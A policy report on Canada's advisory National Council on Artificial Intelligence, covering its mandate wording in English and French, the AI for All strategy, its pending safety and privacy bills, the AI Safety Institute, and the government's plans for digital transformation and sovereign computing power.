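# Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence: Mandate and Advisory Status

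## Background: the AI for All strategy and the offices behind it

On 2 October 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The council's 13 members advise the federal government on artificial intelligence (AI), including how the national AI strategy, AI for All, should develop. The council's role is only advisory.

The council is an advisory body, so the government is free to accept, change or ignore its advice. It is not a regulator, which would have legal power to make or enforce binding rules, for example by inspecting companies, giving them orders or fining them. According to the launch news release, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), ministers and departments remain responsible for making policy decisions and carrying them out.

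### AI for All

The strategy is four months older than the council. Carney presented it in Toronto on 4 June 2026 alongside Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. It is a five-year plan of about 50 pages. The government had missed its deadlines for months, as a law professor pointed out in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. By the time the plan came out, officials had collected more than 11,000 public submissions and the advice of a 28-member task force. *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, a report by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, links to the site's count of the spending in the plan, which is $2.3 billion (all sums here are in Canadian dollars).

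Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) runs the strategy and sets it out in full in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Its reasoning is based on adoption, meaning regular use of AI by businesses, public services and ordinary people. People will not use a technology they distrust, so trust has to come before adoption, which then brings the economic benefits. But those benefits may flow abroad unless Canadian companies build some of the technology and Canada controls some of the machinery it runs on. The strategy's three aims are therefore trust, opportunity and sovereignty, with two of its six pillars under each.

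| Aim | Pillar | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy | Privacy and online safety laws, AI safety research, secure government systems |
| Trust | 6. Building trusted partnerships and global alliances | Common standards and joint investment with allied countries |
| Opportunity | 2. Empowering Canadians | AI training and education, Canadian languages and culture |
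| Opportunity | 3. Powering AI adoption for shared prosperity | Help for smaller businesses, AI in public services |
| Sovereignty | 4. Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation | Computing power, data and research talent |
| Sovereignty | 5. Scaling Canadian champions | Growth capital and government contracts for Canadian AI companies |

The council's mandate also uses two terms from the sovereignty pillars. "Sovereign AI infrastructure" means computing, cloud and data facilities under Canadian control and law. A "national champion" is a domestic company that the government helps grow until it can compete worldwide.

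The strategy's main targets are economic. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It wants to help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031, and separately lists up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young Canadians by the same year. It also hopes higher labour productivity will raise gross domestic product (GDP) by 3 percent, or nearly $200 billion.

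These numbers are less firm than they look. The adoption target requires a fivefold rise and falls due about three years after the five-year plan ends. The jobs figure appears as "up to" 250,000 in the list of outcomes but as "over" 250,000 in the chapter on skills. Officials told reporters that they had calculated job creation under a "high adoption scenario", according to CP24's *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. If adoption grows more slowly than the government hopes, the jobs estimate would presumably be lower. The government calls trust the "north star" of the whole plan but set no numerical target for it.

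### The two weaknesses it is meant to fix

The government identifies slow adoption as the first problem. Statistics Canada found that 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and that 14.5 percent planned to do so by mid-2026. Among small and medium-sized firms, the strategy puts the rate at only about 8 percent, compared with 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and between 29 and 42 percent in the leading Nordic countries. Adoption by individuals is less of a concern, since about 37 percent use AI, which places Canada 15th in the world.

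The government links the low business figures to a public that knows little about AI and does not like it. A study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. Only 24 percent of Canadians report any AI training. Thirty-four percent call AI good for society, 36 percent call it harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada concludes that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints".

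That conclusion fits the public better than it fits companies. According to another Statistics Canada figure in the same document, 78 percent of firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit what they sell. The government calls this a "translation problem", meaning a shortage of practical products for particular industries. But a new privacy law is unlikely to persuade a manufacturer who sees no use for AI. The strategy's reasoning that protecting people also promotes growth holds if distrust is the main obstacle, but if firms can't find a use for the technology, money and working examples will matter more, and the link between safety and growth is much weaker. The government is funding both approaches without clearly settling on either explanation.

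The second weakness is dependence on foreign computing. Canadian researchers train their models on foreign cloud platforms, Canadian companies keep sensitive data in other jurisdictions, and the government relies on infrastructure that Canada does not own. Factories abroad make nearly all of the specialised chips that AI needs. The worry is that data held in another country may fall under that country's rules, and that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw a platform on which Canadians depend. The strategy gives few figures on this dependence, but Global News, citing the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85 percent of Canada's public cloud market.

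The government wants a Canadian alternative alongside foreign suppliers, not self-sufficiency. Under its "build-partner-buy" rule, it builds key capabilities at home where possible and otherwise works with allies or buys what is on the market. It cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and expects large operators who serve both domestic and foreign markets to provide much of it. It also still welcomes foreign investment in data centres.

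### Who does what in Ottawa

In Canada, the Prime Minister chooses the ministers, and together they form the cabinet, which sets government policy. Each minister answers to Parliament for decisions in their own field, regardless of who advised on them. Because of this rule, called ministerial accountability, outside experts can influence a decision without being accountable to Parliament for it.

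Two offices work directly for Prime Minister Mark Carney. The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) consists of his political staff. The Privy Council Office (PCO) is a non-partisan department of public servants that serves the Prime Minister and cabinet and coordinates the other departments. A small team inside the PCO supports the council's work. The PMO speaks for Carney about the council and was the source for a news report by The Canadian Press, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026), published three days after the launch.

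ISED is an ordinary department with programs and budgets. It runs AI for All and looks after the older federal AI advisory bodies. Solomon has held the AI portfolio since May 2025, when Carney created it. BetaKit reported that his office led the work on the strategy. ISED issues his announcements, and did so as recently as 25 November with *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026), for an event on computing power.

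His title is broader than his authority, though. Mélanie Joly, the Minister of Industry, and Patty Hajdu, the Minister of Jobs and Families, spoke for the strategy in the Prime Minister of Canada's June release because they are responsible for industrial policy and retraining. Marc Miller, the minister for Canadian identity and culture, is responsible for the online safety bill. Several ministers can therefore share responsibility for a question such as whether teenagers should have access to AI chatbots.

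Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is responsible for AI for All, while the council's support staff work in the Privy Council Office, which serves the Prime Minister. ISED says the council will complement its own work and help inform the "continued evolution" of the strategy. But this makes the council a second source of advice on a strategy that already had two advisory bodies within ISED.

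### The reception in June

Critics mostly accepted the strategy's ambitions but objected to what it left out. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, called it very ambitious but short on detail, and said that the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found in the documents". Avi Lewis, the leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), wanted a regulatory framework before any rush to adopt AI, and pointed out that Canada regulates every other industry, from forestry to banking.

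The protection pillar drew the most specific complaints. It promised new privacy and online safety laws but, as The Logic noted, did not explain how the protections would work, when they would start or who would enforce them. The law firm Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) observed that the government also did not announce a single law covering AI as a whole. Helen Hayes, a doctoral researcher at McGill University, told BetaKit that she had looked for risk assessments focused on children, independent safety audits and standards for AI companions, but had found little beyond literacy programs and a promise of legislation. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, said that nobody could judge the framework until the government showed the actual law. Blair Attard-Frost, who teaches at the University of Alberta, suspected that the government knew it had to regulate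 but was nervous about scaring off investment.

Canada had tried and failed to pass an AI law and an online harms law, and two incidents made the gap harder to excuse. Grok, the AI system on the social platform X, had produced sexualised fake images of real people without their consent. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, it emerged that OpenAI had already banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for misuse connected with violence.

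The strategy's treatment of jobs was also contentious, because it gives a figure for jobs gained but none for jobs lost. In January, the research group Signal49 had projected that AI and automation could at first remove 550,000 jobs by 2030, more than twice the number the government hopes to add. CP24 reported that officials would neither accept nor dispute that projection and said they would monitor the effects. ISED later told Global News that there was "currently little evidence of job losses in Canada due to AI adoption". That may well be true so far, but it does little to show what would happen if adoption were multiplied by five, as the government plans.

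On protection the government's answer was that laws were coming. Carney promised new legislation, regulations and standards at the launch, and said in French that a bill on children and AI would follow within weeks. He kept to that timetable. By 15 June the government had introduced two bills, and on that day the news agency reported the second of them in The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026):

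- Bill C-34, on online safety, would set up a Digital Safety Commission, as its official title in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) makes plain, and would ban social media accounts for children under 16.
- Bill C-36, which Solomon tabled, would rewrite privacy law for the private sector, with fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of a company's global revenue. One new regulator would administer it together with the digital safety rules.

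The bills answer part of the criticism by providing a text to debate and proposing an enforcer, as Bednar had asked. But Bill C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the likely start of the privacy law at about 2030. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) also criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues in Bill C-34 to later regulations.

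One complaint in June came from Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who asked Global News who in government was in charge of meeting the strategy's goals: the Prime Minister, Solomon, a group of ministers, or perhaps ministers supported by a group of experts. The strategy did not specify this. In the strategy's closing pages, the government committed to keep reviewing and updating the plan because AI moves faster than any strategy can anticipate, but it set no date and named no reviewer.

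The October announcement gives the council the job of advising on the "evolution" of AI for All. Because many timelines, safeguards and responsibilities were unsettled in June, advice on revising the strategy could address much of what critics found missing. The Prime Minister of Canada's release identifies those in charge only as "responsible ministers and departments".

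## What the mandate says

The government has published four short descriptions of the council's job, and no two match exactly. Three are in the Prime Minister's October news release: the main body, a statement by Carney, and a list of "Quick facts" at the end. The fourth is the council's entry on ISED's web page about the federal AI advisory bodies.

None of these four texts is a legal document. An advisory body normally has terms of reference, which set out its tasks, membership, length of service, meetings and reporting. Searches up to early December 2026 found no terms of reference for the council, so these texts are the best evidence of its mandate.

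### Comparing the four texts

According to the body of the release, the council will provide "independent, practical advice on Canada's AI transformation". It will advise on how AI for All should evolve, including on accelerating adoption, fostering national champions and building sovereign AI infrastructure. It will also advise on making AI safer, protecting democracy and ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI. ISED repeats both lists almost word for word.

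The Quick facts entry on the council has a different list, and Carney's statement is more general than either. He expects advice on how to deploy AI most effectively, manage its risks and use it to improve Canadians' lives.

| Subject | Body of the release | Quick facts | Carney's statement | ISED's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
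| Safety or risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting democracy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| National champions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Economic competitiveness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Government transformation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Talent and research | No | Yes | No | No |

Adoption is the only one of these subjects that appears in all four texts. The Quick facts omit safety, democracy and national champions. They also list the aims as prosperity, opportunity and sovereignty, while the strategy has trust instead of prosperity. Someone who read only the Quick facts would think the council was concerned with economic growth.

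That is probably an accident of summarising. In the body of the release, the government promises experts on AI safety, governance and oversight, and the word "including" introduces the Quick facts list, so its subjects are only examples. But the government has not published a ranking of these goals, and the texts give no guidance on what the council should do if faster adoption and greater safety conflict.

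"Government transformation" is the vaguest item and could mean anything from chatbots on government websites to the reorganisation of whole departments. *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the PMO described it more narrowly, as the role that AI can play within the public service. The membership fits that reading. Patrick Pichette, chief executive of the new federal agency Digital Transformation Canada, is an ex officio member.

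Only ISED explains how the council relates to the older bodies. It says the council's work will "build on, rather than replace" the work of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2019, and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which deals with risks.

### The French version

The French release, Premier ministre du Canada's *Le premier ministre Carney lance le nouveau Conseil national sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), covers the same subjects and lists the same 13 names as the English one, but some of its verbs are stronger. The council will "advise on" the strategy in the English version, but "formulera des recommandations" (will make recommendations) in the French. People can advise through discussion alone, whereas a recommendation is usually a definite proposal. If the council published its recommendations, outsiders could later compare them with what the government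 did.

The English and French texts also differ on new ideas and partnerships, which the council will be "helping to generate" in English but is to propose ("proposer") in French. On safety and democracy, "its members" will advise in English, whereas in French the council as a whole will make recommendations. This could matter if the 13 members disagree, because they can give separate advice, but a recommendation from the council suggests a common position.

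This difference in wording is weak evidence about the council's mandate. Translators often choose a natural phrase over a literal one, and the French release also uses the ordinary word for advice, "conseils", in its opening description of the council. Neither version requires the council to put anything in writing.

### What the council is asked to do

The texts give the council five kinds of task:

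- **Advise** the government, which is in all four texts.
- **Convene** researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, public servants and international experts, among others.
- **Connect** public and private stakeholders.
- **Identify opportunities** for coordinated action in support of AI for All.
- **Help generate** new ideas, partnerships, "AI-focused missions" and initiatives.

The release mentions connecting people and identifying opportunities only in its Quick facts, and generating missions only in its body. These tasks go beyond answering ministers' questions. To identify opportunities, the council has to start some of the work itself, and if it connects a company with a department, it is acting as a go-between.

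The government has not defined "AI-focused missions". In innovation policy, a mission is usually a large project with a fixed goal, on which government, companies and researchers work together. If the council thought AI could shorten the wait for immigration decisions, for example, it could suggest a target, find companies with suitable products and introduce them to the officials in charge, but it could not commit money, sign a contract or make the department take part.

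None of the texts gives the council power to approve, veto, fund or order anything. They also don't require departments to consult it before making a decision or to show it documents. The council could still have considerable influence, because people who suggest projects and arrange introductions affect which options reach a minister.

The meaning of "convene" is less certain. It may describe the council's members, who include researchers, investors, the head of a federal agency and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The French text slightly supports this reading because it uses one verb, "réunira", for both "convene" and "bring together". "Convene" may instead mean that the council will hold meetings with outsiders. ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* expressly allow the older body to consult industry,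 civil society, academics and the public. No equivalent rule for the new council has turned up, and running consultations would be a lot of work for its small support team in the PCO.

### Implementation and evolution

According to the release's Quick facts, the council will advise on "cross-cutting issues affecting the implementation and evolution" of AI for All. The body of the release and ISED's page mention only evolution. This difference affects how much of the government's current work the council can comment on.

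Implementation means carrying out what is already in the strategy. In June, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised new legislation, investments and programs, so advice on implementation might cover the design of a grant for small businesses or why a program is late. Evolution means changing the strategy. Advice on evolution might include a proposal to add a numerical target for trust or to abandon the business adoption target.

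If the mandate covers the strategy's implementation as well as its evolution, the council can comment on programs while ministers are still running them, instead of working only on the next version of the strategy. That would be more useful, because many of June's critics complained about missing timelines and enforcement, but also more awkward for the departments. ISED's own page omits "implementation", which may be deliberate or may only be because the text is shorter.

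Journalists took the broader view of the mandate. Hemmadi wrote that the group would advise on the strategy's "roll-out", and Dino (2026), in *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*, wrote that it would advise on both implementing and evolving the strategy. They are probably right, since the phrase comes from the Prime Minister's release.

But "cross-cutting" narrows the scope again. A delay inside a single ISED program would not obviously qualify, but a question shared among ministers, such as teenagers' use of AI chatbots, would. The PMO similarly said that Carney would pay particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026).

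### Where the mandate might stop

Some subjects are hard to place. The answers below are interpretations of the published wording and have no official standing.

**Military AI.** None of the four texts mentions defence, the armed forces or national security, but ISED's terms of reference for the older Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence list national security among its subjects. The new council's mandate does include sovereignty, and one of its members, Jody Thomas, is a former national security adviser, so advice on whether the armed forces should use Canadian data centres would fit easily under sovereign AI infrastructure. It is less clear whether the mandate covers advice on autonomous weapons. The phrase "Canada's AI transformation" is broad enough to include it, but none of the texts assigns it to the council.

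**AI in hospitals.** Provinces run Canada's hospitals, and the council advises the federal government. It could recommend federal funding for medical AI or changes to federal rules on medical devices, but the federal government doesn't decide which software an Ontario hospital buys. This division of powers is awkward because Carney launched AI for All at Toronto General Hospital, at an event that presented health care as a model for the national approach, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Carney launches ‘AI for all’ strategy*. The council's connecting role may help, since "public stakeholders" need not be federal and it could presumably invite provincial health officials to a discussion.

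If a parent complained that a chatbot had harmed a child, the council would have no power to investigate, question the company or award compensation, because none of its tasks involves judging individual cases. It could use the incident as evidence for general advice on chatbots and children, but the complaint would have to go to a regulator or a court.

The government wants advice on "accelerating adoption", and Carney's statement assumes that Canada will deploy AI. A council that recommended a general slowdown would be rejecting the premise of the government's request. It could still do so, because nothing in the texts forbids unwelcome advice and the government has promised that the advice will be independent. A narrower proposal, such as delaying AI companions for children until independent testers have examined them, would fit the mandate much better because it would count as advice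 on making AI safer, even though it would slow adoption of one kind of product.

### Published and unpublished rules

The government has published the council's name, launch date and members, the general subjects it will cover, and the source of its staff support. Searches for this report found very little about how the council will operate.

The older Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence is a useful comparison because ISED has put its rules online.

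| Item | Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | The council |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Published | None found |
| Length of service | Two years, renewable for two more | None found |
| Chair | Co-chairs appointed by the minister | None found |
| Budget | None in its terms of reference | None found |
| Meeting schedule | Four to six a year, or as required | None found |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Published | None found |
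| Duty to report | None; it may contribute to reports when asked | None found |
| Government's duty to reply | None in its terms of reference | None found |

A rule marked "none found" may still exist, because the searches covered news reports and the open web but not the PCO's website, formal cabinet orders or the transcripts of parliamentary debates. The council may also have internal rules that the government has not released. The October release does not identify a chair in its list of members, which is alphabetical except for Pichette, who comes last as the ex officio member.

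Outsiders do not know how long members are meant to serve, so they cannot tell whether a member who leaves has resigned, been replaced or finished a term. Without a duty to report, the council could give all its advice in private conversation. If the government has no duty to reply, it can ignore a recommendation without explaining why.

The comparison also shows the limits of published rules, since the older body has no general duty to publish its advice and ISED must approve any report before publication. ISED's *Meeting summaries* gives outsiders some record of the body's discussions, including an account of a videoconference on 25 June 2025. France has gone further, with an AI and Digital Council that meets at least three times a year, sets an annual work program and sends a yearly activity report to the President, the Prime Minister and the responsible minister, according to the council's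 *The AI and Digital Council*.

The searches found no record that Canada's council had met or issued a report or recommendation. In early November, ISED's page still described the council's work in the future tense. A separate federal advisory council, on AI and the world of work, held its first meeting on 5 October, three days after the launch, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Le premier ministre jouera un «rôle actif» au sein du nouveau conseil* (2026).

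A body that meets four to six times a year would have held only about one meeting in these two months, and the council may well have met in private. No published rule found so far requires it to disclose that it has met.

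## What it advises on: risk, public services and domestic AI capacity

Most of the council's subjects concern the risks of AI, the government's own use of it, or the companies and computing power that Canada wants at home. AI for All already contained commitments on each of these, and ministers have kept acting on them since the council's launch. By early December the government had joined two international statements on AI safety, presented a budget with $1 billion for its own technology, and enlarged a fund for computing power. Because this work is already under way, the council's advice is most likely to change the result where the government has set a goal or set aside money but has not decided how to reach the goal or spend the money.

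### Testing, standards and law

A government can manage the risks of AI by testing systems and setting standards for them, or by passing laws. For example, to test how a chatbot talks to a 13-year-old about self-harm, a tester could pose as the child a thousand times and count the dangerous replies. A standard would specify how to run that test and how many dangerous replies are too many. But a company could still sell a chatbot that failed unless Parliament made the standard binding and gave a regulator the power to enforce it.

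Testers can change their methods as soon as a new model comes out, while laws take years. But laws reach companies that would never volunteer for a test. Testing and laws depend on each other, because a regulator that can't measure how a chatbot behaves will struggle to prove that its maker broke the law.

The government chose both in AI for All. On the legal side it promised the privacy and online safety laws that are now before Parliament, and a continued review of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal information. On the testing side, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists these measures:

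- $50 million to expand the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI)
- a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" program to help people recognise trustworthy products
- renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program
- work on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content

The November budget added $176.3 million over five years for the new commission that would enforce both bills, according to *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), an analysis for the Canadian Shield Institute. That is about three and a half times the new money for CAISI, although the commission would also police social media and privacy.

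Schmitz (2026) reported in *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming* that Bea Bruske, president of the Canadian Labour Congress, welcomed the strategy but called for stronger AI laws, independent oversight and protection against surveillance and discrimination.

### The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute

The government announced CAISI in November 2024 as Canada's counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, a database of national AI policies. CAISI is part of ISED, so Solomon is responsible for it.

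CAISI does two kinds of work, according to its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It pays outside experts, through the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, to study safety questions, and it runs projects on the government's own priorities, including joint tests with other countries. Its subjects range from impersonation and fraud to AI systems that may be dangerous or escape human oversight. It also gives guidance to developers, users and the public, but it can't order a company to change or withdraw a model.

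So far the scale is small. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded $2.4 million through the research program in 2025. CAISI published its first blog post in July 2026, on what information evaluators should share about their tests. This is a sensible subject, because a score means little to readers who do not know which version of a model the testers used or what they asked it. The government promised "transparent evaluations of AI models" in June, but CAISI's page does not yet list one for a named commercial model.

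Canada has done more of its recent safety work abroad. In September, Solomon told reporters that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). That same week, Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time. On 13 October, eleven days after the council's launch, Canada and Britain agreed to share more information about these models, work on common security standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*). This is probably the cheapest way for a small institute to learn, since Britain has the stronger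 record in testing.

Canada then joined five other governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Toronto-based Cohere in signing a declaration on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and they want independent outsiders to do some of the evaluation. In Canada, the promise of compliance has little to apply to yet because no Canadian authority sets binding safety standards for frontier models.

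Outside advice could help settle how CAISI publishes its results. If it names the products that do badly, companies that now cooperate voluntarily may stop giving it early access to their models, but results without names would not help a school board choose a chatbot. Security researchers who find software flaws often give the maker a fixed period to repair them before publishing, and the council could recommend the same for AI models. The Paris declaration favours publication, but its term "non-sensitive" is open to broad interpretation.

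The certification program raises a similar problem. If the label is voluntary, the makers of weak products won't apply. The government could require the label for its own purchases, probably without a new law, which would give many companies a reason to earn it. But the cost would burden small companies most, including Canadian ones that the government is trying to help. Solomon would have to weigh that, and a council that includes both investors and safety researchers is a reasonable place to get advice.

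### Deepfakes, elections and children

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. The government's most concrete measure against deepfakes is the Protecting Victims Act, which it introduced in December 2025. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's June release, the Act would ban people from distributing sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown.

The strategy has little detail on election threats such as a fake recording of a party leader confessing to fraud three days before a vote. In a single sentence, the government promises to protect elections and democratic institutions from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference, but it specifies no funding, date or responsible agency.

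Watermarks would only partly help. A watermark is a signal that an AI tool places in the content it produces so that software can later identify its source, but someone who wants to deceive voters can use a tool that doesn't add one. Journalists can also work to detect fakes, and researchers at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, have built a free fact-checking assistant for this with Radio-Canada as a partner. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports that the assistant improved the detection of misinformation by up to 20 percent across several AI models. This helps, but a reporter still has to see the fake and publish a correction before people vote.

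The hardest choice is who should judge during a campaign whether a recording is fake. Ministers are candidates, so voters would have good reason to distrust a government office that declared a damaging recording fake. The council could recommend leaving the job to an independent body or to news organisations, and suggest how quickly they should respond. Because the strategy names no agency, a well-argued proposal could have more effect here than on subjects where a department already has a plan.

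The main decisions about children have moved into the two bills, under Solomon and Miller, but later regulations would settle much of the detail. For example, someone will have to decide whether a company may release a chatbot to teenagers after doing its own testing or must have an outside tester examine it first. The council could advise on that without any change to either bill.

### Digital Transformation Canada

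The government also wants to use AI itself. In AI for All, it promised to process applications faster, cut paperwork for public servants and buy more from Canadian technology companies. It required that people keep oversight of meaningful decisions, which it calls a "human-in-the-loop" approach, and that its AI systems work equally well in English and French.

In June the government planned to do much of the buying through an Office of Digital Transformation. On 3 September Carney announced a new and larger federal organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, under Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement. According to the Prime Minister's release, it combines Shared Services Canada, the government's existing IT department, with the Canadian Digital Service and selected teams from the Treasury Board Secretariat and the procurement department.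 Its chief executive is Patrick Pichette, who was Google's chief financial officer from 2008 to 2015.

The organisation is to develop systems that several departments can share, so that each does not have to pay for its own. It is also to use federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies test and sell their products, and to give public servants more modern and secure tools. These aims will sometimes conflict, because the cheapest shared system may well come from an American supplier.

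The 5 November budget put $1 billion into a Government Transformation Fund to speed up IT projects, and another $21.8 million into fellowships that will bring in outside experts. The strategy had promised such a program in June. Osborne found no detail on what the $1 billion will pay for. She thought it could support Canadian-built systems, but warned that it could also leave the government permanently renting foreign ones.

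The government is spending this money while it remains on course to cut the public service by 10 percent by 2029, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. Departments could use AI to improve a service with the staff they have, or to maintain it with fewer people. If the job cuts arrive before the tools work, applicants will wait longer. The council could press ministers to choose a measure of success, such as waiting times or wrong decisions, and to publish it before the cuts take effect.

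Keeping the promise of human oversight also depends on staff numbers. An official who had to approve 200 AI recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have two and a quarter minutes for each, without a break. The official could catch an obvious mistake in that time but could hardly read a complicated file, and so would rarely change anything. The strategy does not define which decisions are "meaningful" or how much time a reviewer should have. Experts could advise on both, perhaps by proposing that departments add known errors to the recommendations and check how many the reviewers find.

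### Pichette's ex officio seat

Pichette is an ex officio member of the council because he runs Digital Transformation Canada, so his successor would presumably inherit the seat.

The arrangement gives the council a direct link to the organisation that would carry out some of its advice. If members proposed a shared translation system for all departments, Pichette could tell them at the same meeting whether the government already had one, what it would cost to connect and which contracts would be an obstacle. Advisory bodies often produce ideas that nobody in government can use, and he could help this one avoid some of them. He could also quickly take a good idea back to his staff, although he would still need Lightbound's authority for any policy decision.

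But the council is also supposed to advise on government transformation, which includes Pichette's own work. Members may find it awkward to recommend that the government cancel one of his projects while he is in the room. Like any manager, he also has an interest in advice that favours a bigger budget for his organisation. The usual remedy is for such a member to explain the facts and then leave while the others agree on their advice. No published rule found so far requires Pichette to do so. Separately, Hemmadi reported in September that Pichette had led investments in Cohere and other Canadian companies as a partner at Inovia Capital.

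### Health care as the first mission

The "AI-focused missions" in the council's mandate probably refer to the strategy's AI Missions Program, which begins with $200 million for improving Canadians' health. Another $100 million goes to linking health data sets with the Canadian Institute for Health Information, and $100 million more to extending VITAL, a platform for hospital data, to five additional provinces.

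The government's best example is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It monitors patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data, and warns staff hours before a patient is likely to get much worse. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital turned it on, according to a Canadian Medical Association Journal study that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites. The study compared deaths before and after, so other changes on the ward could account for some of the drop, but the evidence is still much stronger than it is for most hospital AI products.

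Outside advice could affect which health problem the government tackles first. The strategy mentions access to family doctors, emergency room waits, avoidable visits and doctors' paperwork, and $200 million will not achieve much if the government spreads it over all of them. Advice could also affect later missions, which the government has promised in other priority sectors without yet setting their targets or order.

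### Computing power

The council advises on domestic capacity more than any other subject, meaning the computers, companies and investment that Canada wants within its borders. Much of the computing plan is older than AI for All. It began in the 2024 budget as a five-year, $2 billion program. ISED leads it, according to *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD database. The money supports private data centres, public supercomputing and a fund that helps companies pay for computing power.

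| Measure | Size | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputer | Part of the $2 billion program | Applications opened in April 2026; completion planned by 2031 |
| Compute Access Fund | $1 billion after a $700 million increase | New terms and first call reported in November 2026 |
| Large Canadian data centres | 850 megawatts proposed by 2030 | Government was finalising partnerships in June 2026 |
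| Computing for Canadian AI companies | 500 megawatts | Promised in the November 2026 budget; plan still in development |

The supercomputer is intended for researchers and smaller companies. The government opened applications to build it on 15 April (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). Startups that need to train models before it arrives in 2031 will need other computing power, so the Compute Access Fund matters more in the short run. The fund helps companies pay cloud providers for processing power. Its top-up will favour Canadian-owned clouds, and the first call for applications is aimed at health and life sciences, according to Potter (2026) in *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*.

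The 500-megawatt promise is meant to solve a different problem, which is financing. Banks won't finance construction of a data centre until customers commit years in advance. A large foreign company with good credit can make that commitment, but a young Canadian one usually can't. Ali Asaria of the company Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (*Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, 2026).

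The government proposes to guarantee these companies' offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises in advance to purchase a certain amount of computing. Under this guarantee, called a backstop, the government would cover the shortfall if the buyer could not pay. A group of startups could then jointly reserve part of a new data centre, and the builder's bank could rely on the government's guarantee. This would cost taxpayers little if the startups did well, but if demand for AI fell and several of them failed together, the government would have to pay for unused computers.

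Another 500 megawatts would more than double Canada's available AI data centre capacity, which is about 300 megawatts according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited by BetaKit. But commercial users are expected to need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, according to the strategy. The 850 megawatts proposed for large data centres would meet only about 15 percent of that, and this proposal may overlap with the 500-megawatt plan. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the Prime Minister who helped design the $2 billion program, still called 500 megawatts a reasonable target.

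These plans warrant some caution. In December 2024 the previous government promised $15 billion in financing for data centres, but The Logic reported that the program never launched. The new program uses the government's credit, so it depends on François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, as well as on Solomon. The council could advise them on who qualifies for a guarantee, how much risk the startups should carry, and whether the government should buy any unused capacity for its own departments.

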